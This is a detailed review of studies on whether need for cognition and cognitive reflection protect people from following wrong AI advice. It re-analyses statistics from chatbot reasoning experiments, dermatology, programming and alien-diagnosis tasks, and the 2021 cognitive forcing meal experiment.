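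That p-value is misleading. The test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, but it should have fewer than 485 if each person counts once. The analysis apparently entered each person's NFC score again for every problem they attempted, as though one participant's seven answers came from different people. Counting each person once would reduce the t statistic from 6.2 to about 2.4, which is still significant by the usual standard (p of about .02) but not overwhelming evidence.

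An independent test, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), found that NFC did not significantly predict people's use of AI on easy and difficult tasks (β = −0.07, p = .50). Positive attitudes to AI did predict use (β = 0.26, p < .001). Trust in AI likewise predicted consulting it in Shaw and Nave's first two studies. Whether people consult AI seems to depend more on their opinion of it than on their NFC.

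### After the chatbot has answered

In Study 2, NFC again did not significantly predict whether people followed the AI after consulting it (odds ratio about 0.84, p = .16). But when Shaw and Nave combined all their data, including an extra online sample, they found that among people who had consulted a wrong AI, the odds of surrender were less than half as high for each standard deviation increase in NFC (odds ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.64).

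The combined result partly reflects a larger sample. In Study 1, people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer on only about 440 trials, and they overrode it on about 90 of those. The study's confidence interval for NFC, 0.36 to 1.51, includes both the later estimate of 0.46 and no effect. Study 1 therefore had too few overrides to determine whether NFC mattered after consultation.

Study 2 is harder to reconcile, since its interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.08 and excludes 0.46. But its analysis covered all consulted trials, so it combined following right answers with following wrong ones. A person who accepts good advice and rejects bad advice can follow the AI about as often overall as someone who does neither well. Fluid intelligence also had no significant effect in that analysis (p = .48), despite its strong effect on following wrong answers in Study 1.

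The combined analysis used only wrong-AI trials, and it also changed what counted as success. Shaw and Nave sorted these trials into three groups:

| After consulting a wrong AI | Share of trials | Shaw and Nave's label |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's wrong answer | 73.2% | cognitive surrender |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 19.7% | cognitive offloading |
| Rejected it and gave another wrong answer | 7.1% | failed override |

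The odds ratio of 0.46 compares surrender with offloading. To count as offloading, a participant had to reject the chatbot's answer and also solve the problem. Someone who suspected that 10 cents was wrong but wrote 15 cents had overridden the AI, but did not count as offloading. This definition favours good problem-solvers, and people high in NFC are somewhat more likely to be good at CRT problems. "Offloading" is also a strange name for this group, since a person who ignores the chatbot and works out the answer has delegated little.

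When people choose whether to consult a chatbot, that choice complicates any later comparison of how they handle its answers. If people high in NFC consulted it only on problems they could not solve, while others consulted it on nearly everything, the high-NFC group would be less able to spot its mistakes, and NFC would look less protective than it is. If they instead solved each problem first and used the chatbot to confirm their answer, they would be readier to spot a mistake, and NFC would look more protective than it is. Randomising the chatbot's accuracy does not remove this difference, because participants still decide when to ask.

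Jones and colleagues avoided the problem by having participants answer 30 questions alone and then giving all of them advice on five. High-NFC participants resisted the advice more, which is therefore some evidence that NFC affects how people respond to advice once they have received it. However, these participants may have resisted good advice as well as bad.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from Shaw and Nave's business school, says people who enjoy thinking and reason well are more likely to notice a faulty answer and push back. Study 1 and the combined data both support the claim about pushing back for fluid intelligence, but only the combined data support it for need for cognition. None of the experiments measured whether people noticed that an answer was faulty.

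### Need for cognition compared with intelligence and trust

Shaw and Nave also used the combined data to measure how much people's accuracy depended on the AI's. For a typical participant, the odds of a right answer were 16 times as high when the AI was correct as when it was wrong. Because this figure compares odds, it doesn't mean people gave 16 times as many right answers. In Study 1, accuracy was 71.0% when the AI was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, which gives a ratio of odds of only about 5. The statistical model's figure is larger because it estimates the gap for one person on one problem, after allowing for differences in skill and difficulty that make the gap look smaller in group averages.

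They then tested whether each trait changed the size of this gap. These are interaction tests of the kind that moderation requires. An odds ratio below 1 means that people with more of the trait had a smaller gap. Multiplying it by 16 gives the approximate gap for someone one standard deviation above average:

| One standard deviation more of | Effect on the gap | 95% interval | Approximate gap in odds | Accuracy with a wrong AI |
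|---|---|---|---|---|
| (average person) | – | – | 16 to 1 | 16% |
| Need for cognition | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 13 to 1 | 18% |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.83 | 11 to 1 | 21% |
| Trust in AI | 2.81 | 2.36 to 3.34 | 45 to 1 | 6% |

The last column is illustrative and assumes that each person gets 75% right when the AI is correct, which is odds of 3 to 1. For the average person, a gap of 16 to 1 means the odds are 16 times lower when the AI is wrong, or 3 to 16, which is about 16% right. The gaps are also approximate, because they combine an overall estimate with effects that may come from a separately fitted model.

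The effect of NFC is statistically significant (p = .032) but small, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1. At the favourable end of the interval, one standard deviation more NFC would reduce the gap from 16:1 to about 11:1, and at the other end it would barely change the gap. Fluid intelligence has about twice the effect of NFC on the models' logarithmic scale, although the two intervals overlap. Trust has more than five times the effect of NFC, in the opposite direction. The correlations among the trait measures in Study 1 were all between −0.19 and 0.18, so NFC is not just a proxy for intelligence or distrust here.

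Some of the difference in strength could come from the questionnaires. A five-item NFC form may be less reliable than the full scale, which would weaken NFC's apparent effect. Trust probably leads to reliance, but participants answered the trust questions after the task, so having just relied on the chatbot for six problems may also have led them to report more trust. That would strengthen trust's apparent effect.

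A smaller gap is also not always an advantage. People who never open the chatbot have almost no gap, because the AI's accuracy cannot affect their answers, but they also gain nothing when it is right. Shaw and Nave accurately describe people high in NFC as more resistant to the AI's influence, but such people may still rely on it too little.

### Paying people to be right

If people follow wrong answers because they do not care enough to check them, giving them a reason to care should make them do so less often. In Study 3, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and gave 238 of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. These participants also learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. The others received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

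Among people who had consulted the chatbot, incentives with feedback raised overrides of wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3% and lowered overrides of correct answers from 12.4% to 7.8%. People thus became more selective about which answers they rejected. The difference between the two override rates was 7.6 points without incentives and feedback, which was not significant, and 34.5 points with them.

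Still, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they asked for. The improvement also looks less impressive beside what the same people could do alone. Everyone in Study 3 solved one randomly chosen problem without the chatbot:

| Study 3 accuracy | No chatbot | Wrong AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

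Incentives and feedback made people better at the problems overall, but people still did much worse with a wrong AI than they did unaided. The loss was 7 points larger in the rewarded group, though chance could easily produce that difference because the unaided figures come from only one problem per person. The data do not show that incentives and feedback reduced the harm relative to unaided performance.

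The experiment also doesn't show whether the money or the feedback produced the effect. Feedback encourages effort, but it also corrects participants' view of the chatbot, because after a few problems they have seen that its answers are often wrong. Jones and colleagues likewise found that participants adjusted to an adviser's accuracy only when they received feedback.

People high and low in NFC may have responded differently to the incentives. Nave told The Capitol Forum that people who don't enjoy difficult multiplication may not bother with it for nothing but will probably do it for $100. On that view, payment substitutes for NFC and should help people low in NFC most, since the others were already making the effort. This would narrow the gap between the groups. But if everyone tries harder when paid and only keen or able thinkers find the mistake, the gap would widen.

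Shaw and Nave report the effect of incentives and feedback on overrides, and separately the effect of NFC across all the data, but their main text reports no test of an interaction between the two. They did report interaction tests for time pressure in Study 2, where half of the participants had 30 seconds per problem. The timer did not detectably change the link between NFC and consulting the AI (p = .61) or between NFC and following it (p = .58). These results are not evidence about rewards, and they are weak evidence even about time pressure, since detecting interactions requires large samples.

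### Avoiding an AI is different from verifying it

Avoiding the chatbot was reasonable in these experiments because the chatbot was wrong half the time. In the untimed half of Study 2, frequent users got 80.0% right when the AI was correct and 20.4% right when it was wrong, an average of 50.2%. People who used it once or never got 51.5% right, so using the chatbot brought no overall benefit.

If the AI were right nine times out of ten and people behaved the same way, frequent users would get 74% of answers right (0.9 × 80.0 + 0.1 × 20.4), while people who avoided it would stay at about 52%. This is only an illustration, because the two groups chose their own habits and may differ in other ways. On these figures, frequent users would do better than avoiders once the AI was right a little more than half the time, and people who consult an AI usually have reason to expect better accuracy than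 that. Nave similarly told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right.

People who consult a chatbot, test its answer and reject it only when it fails the test keep most of the benefit of consulting it, and they do well whether the AI is right 50% or 90% of the time. NFC would be a valuable protection if it led people to do this. The combined data suggest that it may, but better problem-solvers score higher on the measure behind that result, and no one recorded whether participants tested the answers.

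The choice of problems also limits the findings. The planted error was always the intuitive answer, so catching it required people to doubt something that already felt right. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to do this. In their introduction, Shaw and Nave list lower cognitive reflection among the characteristics of people who surrender, but the CRT was the task in all three studies and participants took no separate reflection test. A CRT score obtained with a manipulated chatbot available is not a clean measure of someone's reflection, and using it to explain their response to the chatbot would be circular.

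Finally, people can avoid an AI only when using it is optional. In the meal experiment, the suggestion appeared on the screen whether participants wanted it or not, as suggestions do in many clinical and workplace systems. If NFC works mainly by keeping people from consulting the AI, it will protect them very little in these settings.

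## Evidence from other tasks and professions

Shaw and Nave's participants solved short reasoning problems in which the planted error was always the intuitive answer. Other researchers have measured need for cognition (NFC) or cognitive reflection in people doing different work, such as dermatologists rating skin lesions and students solving programming problems. Their results seem to conflict: people high in NFC trusted algorithms more in one study, gave in to a chatbot less often in another, and relied on AI about as much as everyone else in a third. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different outcomes, namely trusting an AI, following its advice, and following its wrong advice.

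### Why better judgement can raise or lower reliance

Suppose a keen thinker follows 90% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, while a reluctant thinker follows 80% and 60%. How often each of them follows the AI overall depends on how often it is right:

share followed = AI accuracy × share of right answers followed + (1 − AI accuracy) × share of wrong answers followed

| AI accuracy | Keen thinker follows | Reluctant thinker follows |
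|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 70% |
| 67% | 73% | 73% |
| 90% | 85% | 78% |

The keen thinker has better judgement in every row and overrelies 20 percentage points less. But a researcher who recorded only how often people followed the AI would conclude that keen thinkers rely on it less, equally or more, depending on how accurate the AI was in the experiment. NFC could therefore protect people from wrong advice even if it correlates positively with general reliance, and a negative correlation may only mean that people high in NFC reject the AI's advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

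### Trust and the weight people give to advice

The clearest positive result comes from a pre-ChatGPT study of algorithms that predict reoffending. In *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, Waggoner and Kennedy (2022) asked 395 people on Mechanical Turk how far they agreed with eight statements about algorithms, such as that algorithms help organisations make good decisions. Each extra point on a five-point NFC scale was associated with 0.25 more points of trust on a seven-point scale.

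Participants answered the trust questions once, but the analysis has 3,022 rows, apparently because it entered each person's answers about eight times. Shaw and Nave's comparison of frequent and infrequent users did much the same. With one row per person, the standard errors would be nearly three times as large. The NFC result would still be significant, but those for agreeableness and openness to experience would not.

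The NFC scale is a more serious problem. Waggoner and Kennedy describe it as having two items, but only one of the four statements in their appendix is clearly about thinking: "I like having responsibility for handling situations that require a lot of thinking." Someone could agree with it because they like being in charge. The other three statements are about holding opinions.

The same participants then read the records of eight real defendants and estimated each one's chance of committing another crime within two years. After each estimate they saw a number that supposedly came from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves, and could revise their answer. The outcome was the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

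weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first says 40%, sees advice of 80% and changes their answer to 50%, the weight given to the advice is 10/40 = 0.25. On average, participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.29, the judge 0.23 and the survey 0.16.

Waggoner and Kennedy conclude that NFC increases the weight people give to an algorithm relative to humans. Their regression uses the survey as the baseline, so the effect of NFC for the algorithm or the judge is the survey's coefficient plus that source's difference from it. One more point of NFC was associated with 0.047 less weight on the survey, 0.046 more on the algorithm (−0.047 + 0.093) and 0.007 more on the judge (−0.047 + 0.054). About half of the reported difference between algorithm and survey therefore comes from people high in NFC giving the survey less weight.

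The analysis did not separate good advice from bad, so it does not show whether the extra weight was justified. Some participants saw randomly chosen advice, and their results did not differ from those of participants who saw realistic advice.

Partly because of this study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) predicted that NFC would raise both trust in a medical AI and reliance on it. In the study, 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider again. The AI was wrong on five of the 24 images, and the dermatologists knew its overall accuracy was about 80%.

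Neither prediction held. NFC had no significant effect on trust (−0.062, p = .50) or on the weight of advice (0.010, p = .60). The NFC scale is unlikely to be the main problem in this study, since Küper and colleagues used the validated six-item form and it had an alpha of 0.8. The result conflicts only weakly with the earlier one, because the 95% confidence interval for the weight of advice, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.03 to 0.05 per point of NFC and just includes the 0.046 for the reoffending algorithm.

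NFC also had little to explain among the dermatologists, because they barely used the AI. On average, they moved their ratings about a tenth of the way towards the AI's, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. They averaged 15 years' experience, and those with more experience trusted and followed the AI less.

Jones and colleagues, whose chatbots argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions, found a link in the opposite direction. Each additional standard deviation of NFC was associated with 3.9 percentage points less persuasion (p = .005). However, they tested ten subscales of a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, which made a low p-value more likely to arise by chance. After correction for this, the link between NFC and being persuaded narrowly missed significance (p = .054), but the link between NFC and changes in confidence remained significant (p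 = .009).

The results may differ in direction because each kind of advice gave people something different to evaluate. The reoffending algorithm gave a number without reasons, so participants could judge only the source. Waggoner and Kennedy cite earlier research suggesting that people high in NFC who have little information give more weight to expert advice. The chatbots gave fluent arguments full of information, and Jones and colleagues suggest that participants low in NFC were less willing to work through them. On this account, NFC makes people respond to whatever they can evaluate, which may be a source's credentials in one task and the quality of an argument in another. No one has tested this by giving the same people advice with and without reasons, and the studies differ in many other ways.

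Two further studies of students are often relevant to discussions of NFC but provide little evidence on this question. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment at Beijing Normal University on how sceptically 1,000 students treated ChatGPT's answers. According to the article, a general willingness to think mattered more than wanting to check the AI's accuracy on a particular subject. The article gives no effect sizes and does not explain how the researchers measured scepticism, so the more sceptical students may have detected errors better or simply doubted everything more. In *From cognitive need to problematic use*, Kong, Dong and colleagues surveyed 452 students twice to study how low NFC relates to problematic use of generative AI. They use the term for a kind of psychological dependency, which a student can have without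 accepting more of the AI's errors.

### Following wrong advice

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* gave 50 computing students 14 Python problems, each with a recommendation from a chatbot. Six recommendations contained deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis, so accepting them indicated overreliance. Students with a higher need for cognition (NFC) relied on the AI more appropriately (r = 0.371, p = .008) and rejected fewer of its correct recommendations (r = −0.312, p = .027). NFC did not correlate significantly with accepting the flawed recommendations.

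So the significant benefit was in accepting good advice, which is not what people usually have in mind when they describe keen thinkers as resistant to AI. The study does not give the correlation between NFC and overreliance, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Appropriate reliance combines the eight correct recommendations, which students should accept, with the six flawed ones, which they should reject. If the two error rates varied equally and independently across students, the standard deviation of appropriate reliance would be 0.714 times that of either error rate. Writing *x* for the correlation between NFC and rejecting flawed recommendations:

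0.371 × 0.714 = (8/14) × 0.312 + (6/14) × *x*  
0.265 = 0.178 + 0.429*x*  
*x* ≈ 0.20

This suggests a correlation of about −0.2 between NFC and overreliance, but the estimate assumes independence, which may well be wrong. If students who accepted more good advice also tended to accept more bad advice, the correlation would be closer to zero. With only 50 students, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

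It is also unclear whether NFC was responsible for the appropriate reliance. The questionnaire had five items about programming, such as whether students like to understand how code works and try to find a solution before asking for help. Self-rated programming literacy correlated with appropriate reliance about as strongly as NFC did (r = 0.370). Students who enjoy programming probably know more about it, and knowing Python helps in recognising good code. The study did not test NFC while holding programming knowledge constant.

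Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used an invented task so that participants would not differ in prior knowledge. Participants played a doctor who treats aliens, choosing a medicine from each alien's symptoms and a list of rules. In the paper's example, migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquillisers. The screen showed everything participants needed to check the AI's suggestion. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but less good one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Overreliance meant choosing the AI's medicine when it was not the best one.

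In the second experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could, and some of them saw timers on the screen. Swaroop and colleagues divided those who received AI advice into a half that overrelied more and a half that overrelied less. A four-item NFC score did not significantly predict which half people were in. For participants without timers, the paper reports a correlation of −0.31 with 136 degrees of freedom and p = .10.

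Those figures cannot all be right. With 136 degrees of freedom, a correlation of −0.31 would have a p-value of about .0002, and a p-value of .10 would require a correlation of about −0.14. The −0.31 may be a coefficient from a logistic regression, which the paper uses elsewhere to predict the same two groups. In that case, each extra point of NFC would multiply the odds of being in the high-overreliance half by 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.06, and the data would be compatible with a substantial protective effect or with none. For participants with timers, the paper does not list NFC even among the near-significant results.

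Swaroop and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak result: their game-like puzzles may have motivated even people who don't usually enjoy thinking, and a four-item questionnaire is a noisy measure. They also contrast this result with an earlier finding by Buçinca and colleagues that NFC correlates with overreliance, but that experiment analyzed who benefits from cognitive forcing. Some participants in the alien experiment had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. If answering first made reluctant thinkers more careful, pooling this group with the other participants would have weakened the correlation.

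Participants in this experiment differed fairly consistently in how readily they accepted bad suggestions. Judging from the reported test statistics, roughly seven in ten were in the same half of the overreliance ranking during the first ten minutes and the last ten, compared with five in ten by chance. Their answers to four questions about enjoying thought explained little of the variation in overreliance. Skill at this kind of puzzle might explain more.

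The dermatologists also received wrong suggestions, and their results depend heavily on the definition of overreliance. Their final answer was wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases (56%) where the AI was wrong, but in 543 of those 625 their first answer was wrong too. They abandoned a right answer in only 82 of the 569 cases where they had one, a strict overreliance rate of 14%. The 56% is also higher than the rate at which they agreed with the AI, because Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the slider as wrong.

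On average, the AI contradicted only 2.6 of each dermatologist's correct first answers. With so few chances to overrely, a person's strict overreliance score is mostly noise. Küper and colleagues also tested NFC's effect on self-reliance only through changes in trust (0.004, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.019), so an effect that worked another way would not appear in that analysis. For example, a dermatologist with high NFC might trust the AI as much as other dermatologists do but look at the image again whenever it disagrees.

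The traits that did matter for the dermatologists mostly changed how much they followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Those inclined to trust technology trusted this AI more, so they accepted more of both its good and bad advice. Experienced dermatologists accepted less of both. Neither trait made dermatologists better at telling good advice from bad, which NFC would have to do to be useful.

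The results are easier to compare by outcome:

| Outcome | Study | AI errors | Result for people higher in NFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust | Waggoner and Kennedy | not defined | more trust (0.25 points per point of NFC) |
| Self-reported trust | Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 | no significant difference (p = .50) |
| Weight given to advice | Waggoner and Kennedy | not defined | slightly more for an algorithm, less for a survey |
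| Weight given to advice | Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 | no significant difference (p = .60) |
| Being persuaded, by right or wrong arguments | Jones and colleagues | varied | 3.9 points less per standard deviation |
| Rejecting right advice | *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* | 6 of 14 | less often (r = −0.312) |
| Accepting wrong advice | *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* | 6 of 14 | no significant difference |
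| Accepting wrong advice | Swaroop and colleagues | 40% not the best | no significant difference (p = .10) |

Neither study that directly related NFC to accepting wrong advice found a significant link. Any effect was probably protective in both, but each study had too few participants or too short a questionnaire to detect a small one. Shaw and Nave's combined data, with many more trials, did show an effect. A modest protective effect would fit all three results, but so would an effect that varies by task and is larger for puzzles that reward general reasoning than for work that requires knowledge of code or skin disease.

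### Cognitive reflection

There is less evidence on cognitive reflection. To show that it protects people from overreliance, researchers would have to give participants the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), then a different task with some wrong AI advice, and count how often they accept the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave used CRT problems as the task itself. Two other studies measured CRT scores separately and related them to AI, but neither recorded whether people accepted wrong answers.

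*Cognitive style impacts preference for advice seeking from AI* (Yang and Gosline, 2019) suggests that reflective people are more open to algorithms. It reports four studies of 912 people in total, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined owning an investment portfolio and chose how to divide their advice between an algorithm and a human adviser. One study added decisions about hiring, health care and college admissions. People with higher CRT scores generally wanted more of their advice from the algorithm. Most correlations were a little above 0.2, although one was close to zero.

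Yang and Gosline interpret this as reflective people overcoming an intuitive bias against machines. A correlation of 0.2 means CRT scores explain about 4% of the variation in preferences. Some of that may reflect mathematical ability, since people who are comfortable with numbers may find a computer model more appealing. Preferring an algorithm in an imagined situation is also different from accepting its mistakes. A reflective investor could choose an algorithmic adviser and then read its recommendations carefully.

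The more recent study looked at whether students used AI when it was optional. In *Do students need to think hard?*, Moșoi, Maican and colleagues (2025) gave 487 Romanian university students the 18-item NFC scale, an extended CRT and some finance problems. One problem asked how much interest €2,500 would earn in three years at 10% if the interest accumulated. Students could use ChatGPT, a search engine, a spreadsheet or pen and paper, and ticked the ones they had used. The data are from mid-2023, when chatbots were much less capable than they are now.

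According to the abstract, students with high CRT and NFC scores performed better and relied less on AI. The correlations support the first part but not the second:

| | Use of AI | Performance on the finance problems |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Reflective students used AI slightly more, and NFC made almost no difference. Even the direction of these links may depend on who the students are. Reflection was more strongly linked to AI use among economics students, while NFC was more strongly linked to it among the others, most of whom studied psychology. The analysis includes only 487 of the 791 students who enrolled, and those who dislike effortful thinking may have been more likely to drop out.

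Moșoi and colleagues also found that reflection predicted performance less strongly among students who used AI more. They suggest that reflective students may have relied too much on the AI and neglected their own analytical strengths. A simpler explanation, which their model's coefficients seem to support, is that AI helped students who would otherwise have got the problems wrong and made little difference to those who could solve them anyway. For a student with an average CRT score, each standard deviation of AI use went with a gain of 0.144 standard deviations in performance. The interaction between AI use and reflection was −0.145, so the gain was about 0.29 for a student one standard deviation below average in reflection (0.144 + 0.145) and about zero for a student one standard deviation above (0.144 − 0.145).

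That pattern is not evidence of overreliance in either group. The students chose their own tools, so those who used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, and no one recorded what ChatGPT told them. A student who copied a wrong answer and one who received a right answer but mistrusted it would both appear in the data as having used AI and failed.

Research on false news is analogous. Moșoi and colleagues cite Gordon Pennycook and David Rand's work linking cognitive reflection to spotting fake news. In a 2019 paper, Pennycook and Rand argued that people fall for partisan fake news more because they fail to reason than because they reason their way to what they want to believe. PsyPost's *New study links cognitive style to health misinformation detection* describes a similar comparison of NFC and political affiliation for health claims. If people accept an AI's errors for the same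 reason, reflective users should accept fewer of them. But a reader can often dismiss a false headline because it is implausible or comes from a dubious website, whereas an AI's wrong answer may be plausible and come from a system that is usually right. People also tend to ask an AI about things they don't know. Someone who disbelieves every headline will reject all the false ones, so the analogy is useful only where researchers also check whether reflective people still believe true news.

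### Rejecting an error and checking for one

None of the studies of wrong advice shows that people high in NFC or cognitive reflection check an AI's answers more. Direct evidence would require recording whether participants opened a source, ran the code or returned to an image, and comparing those records with their scores on either trait. The dermatologist, programming and alien studies did not make this comparison for NFC, so checking can only be inferred from participants' final answers.

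*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* asked participants afterwards how they had made their decisions, such as whether they had considered the AI's recommendations carefully and evaluated its reasoning. Students who described themselves as careful relied on the AI more appropriately (r = 0.312), and students who thought they had relied on it too much often had (r = 0.355). Self-reports are therefore somewhat informative about behaviour, but the study does not relate them to NFC. Students could also ask the chatbot follow-up questions about its recommendations. Logs of these questions would be more direct evidence of checking than self-reports, although asking the same chatbot is a weak check. The study reports no analysis of these questions.

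The best available evidence of whether people checked the AI's suggestions is how long they spent on each alien puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied more also answered faster. Among participants who saw the AI's suggestion straight away, those without timers took 76 seconds per puzzle on average and accepted 41% of the AI's inferior or wrong suggestions. Those with timers took 41 seconds and accepted 59%. The researchers decided who had a timer, so this comparison is better evidence than the correlation for the claim that having less time leads people to accept more errors. Time is still an ambiguous measure, because a slow participant may be checking the AI's suggestion, solving the puzzle from the beginning or confused by the rules.

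The researchers had response times and NFC scores for these participants but did not report how the two were related. That analysis could show whether people high in NFC spent longer on each puzzle, and whether the extra time explained any reduction in the errors they accepted.

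## How cognitive forcing works, and whom it helped in the 2021 experiment

Cognitive forcing began in medicine as a way to stop doctors from settling on a diagnosis too soon. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), by Pat Croskerry, a specialist in diagnostic error, proposed that doctors in emergency departments should learn to interrupt their own thinking where mistakes are common. Buçinca and colleagues later built similar interruptions into an AI interface. Their experiment with photographs of meals is usually cited for the claim that forcing mainly helps people high in need for cognition (NFC).

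### From hospitals to AI interfaces

Forcing functions vary in how much they leave to a person's judgment. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) gives a strong example, in which a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody there can give one by mistake. Weaker forms include "if this, then that" rules and gentle encouragement. A diagnostic time-out, in which a doctor stops to reconsider, is closer to the weak end. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* recommends one when a patient treated for asthma does not improve, so that the doctor asks whether the patient has asthma at all before adding another drug.

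Croskerry and colleagues describe two habits that resemble later AI designs. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they've examined the patient, so that someone else's opinion doesn't shape their first impression. Surgical teams sometimes plan a pause in the operating room, because decisions made too early tend to be less accurate.

The medical evidence for forcing is mixed. Checklists have helped hospitals reduce bloodstream infections and deaths after surgery, but these mostly remind staff to carry out specific procedures. The evidence for checklists that guide reasoning is weaker. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) proposed three types: a general list of good thinking habits, a list of diagnoses to consider, and a list of common pitfalls for particular diseases. AHRQ, the American agency for healthcare quality, describes a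 trial in which neither of two checklists significantly improved how people read heart traces, although a list with specific medical content had helped in earlier studies. Croskerry and colleagues list nine kinds of forcing function but give no published examples for four of them.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that forcing at the moment of decision works better than teaching doctors about bias beforehand, citing a review and a controlled trial. In the review, which covered 28 studies, forcing strategies improved accuracy, although the studies used very different measures and mostly tested students and early-career doctors. In the trial, medical students who had learned forcing strategies made about as many errors as those who had not. This is evidence against teaching, but the trial did not test forcing at the moment of decision.

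*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested cognitive forcing on doctors and medical students, using ten online cases designed to mislead them. After each case, half of the participants had to complete an on-screen checklist before continuing. The questions were whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group solved 2.8 cases on average and the others 3.1 (p = .49). The checklist group did not take significantly longer, so O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that people clicked through the checklist without thinking. About three quarters of the recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

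Software, including the AI designs, can make people wait or enter an answer, but it cannot make them think while they do so.

### The three forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with ordinary interfaces that show the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. They call the ordinary interfaces simple explainable AI.

In the **on-demand** condition, the participant sees the meal and a button, and the AI's suggestion appears only after a click. People should be more likely to read an explanation they asked for, and earlier research suggests that they resist advice they did not ask for. Buçinca and colleagues call this a light form of forcing, since a participant can click the button at once. A participant can also choose not to click at all, and the paper does not report how often that happened. Some of the benefit could therefore come from people avoiding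 the AI, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants did, instead of evaluating its advice.

In the **update** condition, the participant chooses an ingredient without help, sees the AI's suggestion, and can then change the answer, like the doctor who examines the patient before reading the notes. Buçinca and colleagues expected that disagreement with the AI would make people curious and lead them to look more closely at its explanation. But a participant in a hurry can enter anything at the first step and copy the AI at the second.

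In the **wait** condition, the participant sees the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appears. The delay is meant to get people to form their own hypothesis and then check whether the explanation supports it, but they could also spend the time looking at something else.

Simple explainable AI came in two versions. One showed the AI's suggestion and explanation, and the other added the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was uncertain. A sixth group of participants worked without AI. Buçinca and colleagues first compared the three forcing designs, taken together, with the two simple designs. They then compared the designs within each category and found no significant differences. The experiment is therefore evidence about forcing in general and does not show which design works best.

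### The meal task

For each meal, participants first chose one ingredient to remove. They chose from a list of about ten, which included the main ingredients in the photograph and several that were not in it. They then chose a replacement from a second list of about ten. Someone choosing at random would pick the high-carbohydrate ingredient 10% of the time and make both choices correctly 1% of the time.

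A decision counted as fully correct only if the participant found the right ingredient and also picked its best replacement, and a formula determined which replacement was best. It measured flavour similarity as the number of flavour molecules two ingredients share, divided by the number of different molecules in the two together. It then combined this with the reduction in carbohydrates using a harmonic mean, which favours options that do reasonably well on both:

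score = 2 × carbohydrate reduction × flavour similarity / (carbohydrate reduction + flavour similarity)

In an invented example, a replacement that removes 90% of the carbohydrates and has 30% flavour similarity scores 0.45, while one with 60% on both measures scores 0.60. A participant could reject the AI's mistake, correctly identify the rice as the ingredient to replace, and still lose the point by choosing the replacement with the second-highest score.

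Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, using a different interface in each block. The first question in each block was for practice. Of the other 12, the simulated AI got nine right and three wrong. Buçinca and colleagues planted the errors to control their type and number.

The researchers recruited 260 American workers on Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 each, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three recruitment batches. They removed 49 people who had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate in more than 55% of questions, and another 12 who had used only experimental designs that the paper does not cover, leaving 199. About 65% of those who gave their details were men, and 86% had a college degree or were studying for one.

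### What forcing changed on average

The last row of this table is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in the paper. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the value for simple explainable AI, for example, is (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72.

| | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
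| AI wrong: chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: fully correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| AI right: found the right ingredient (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

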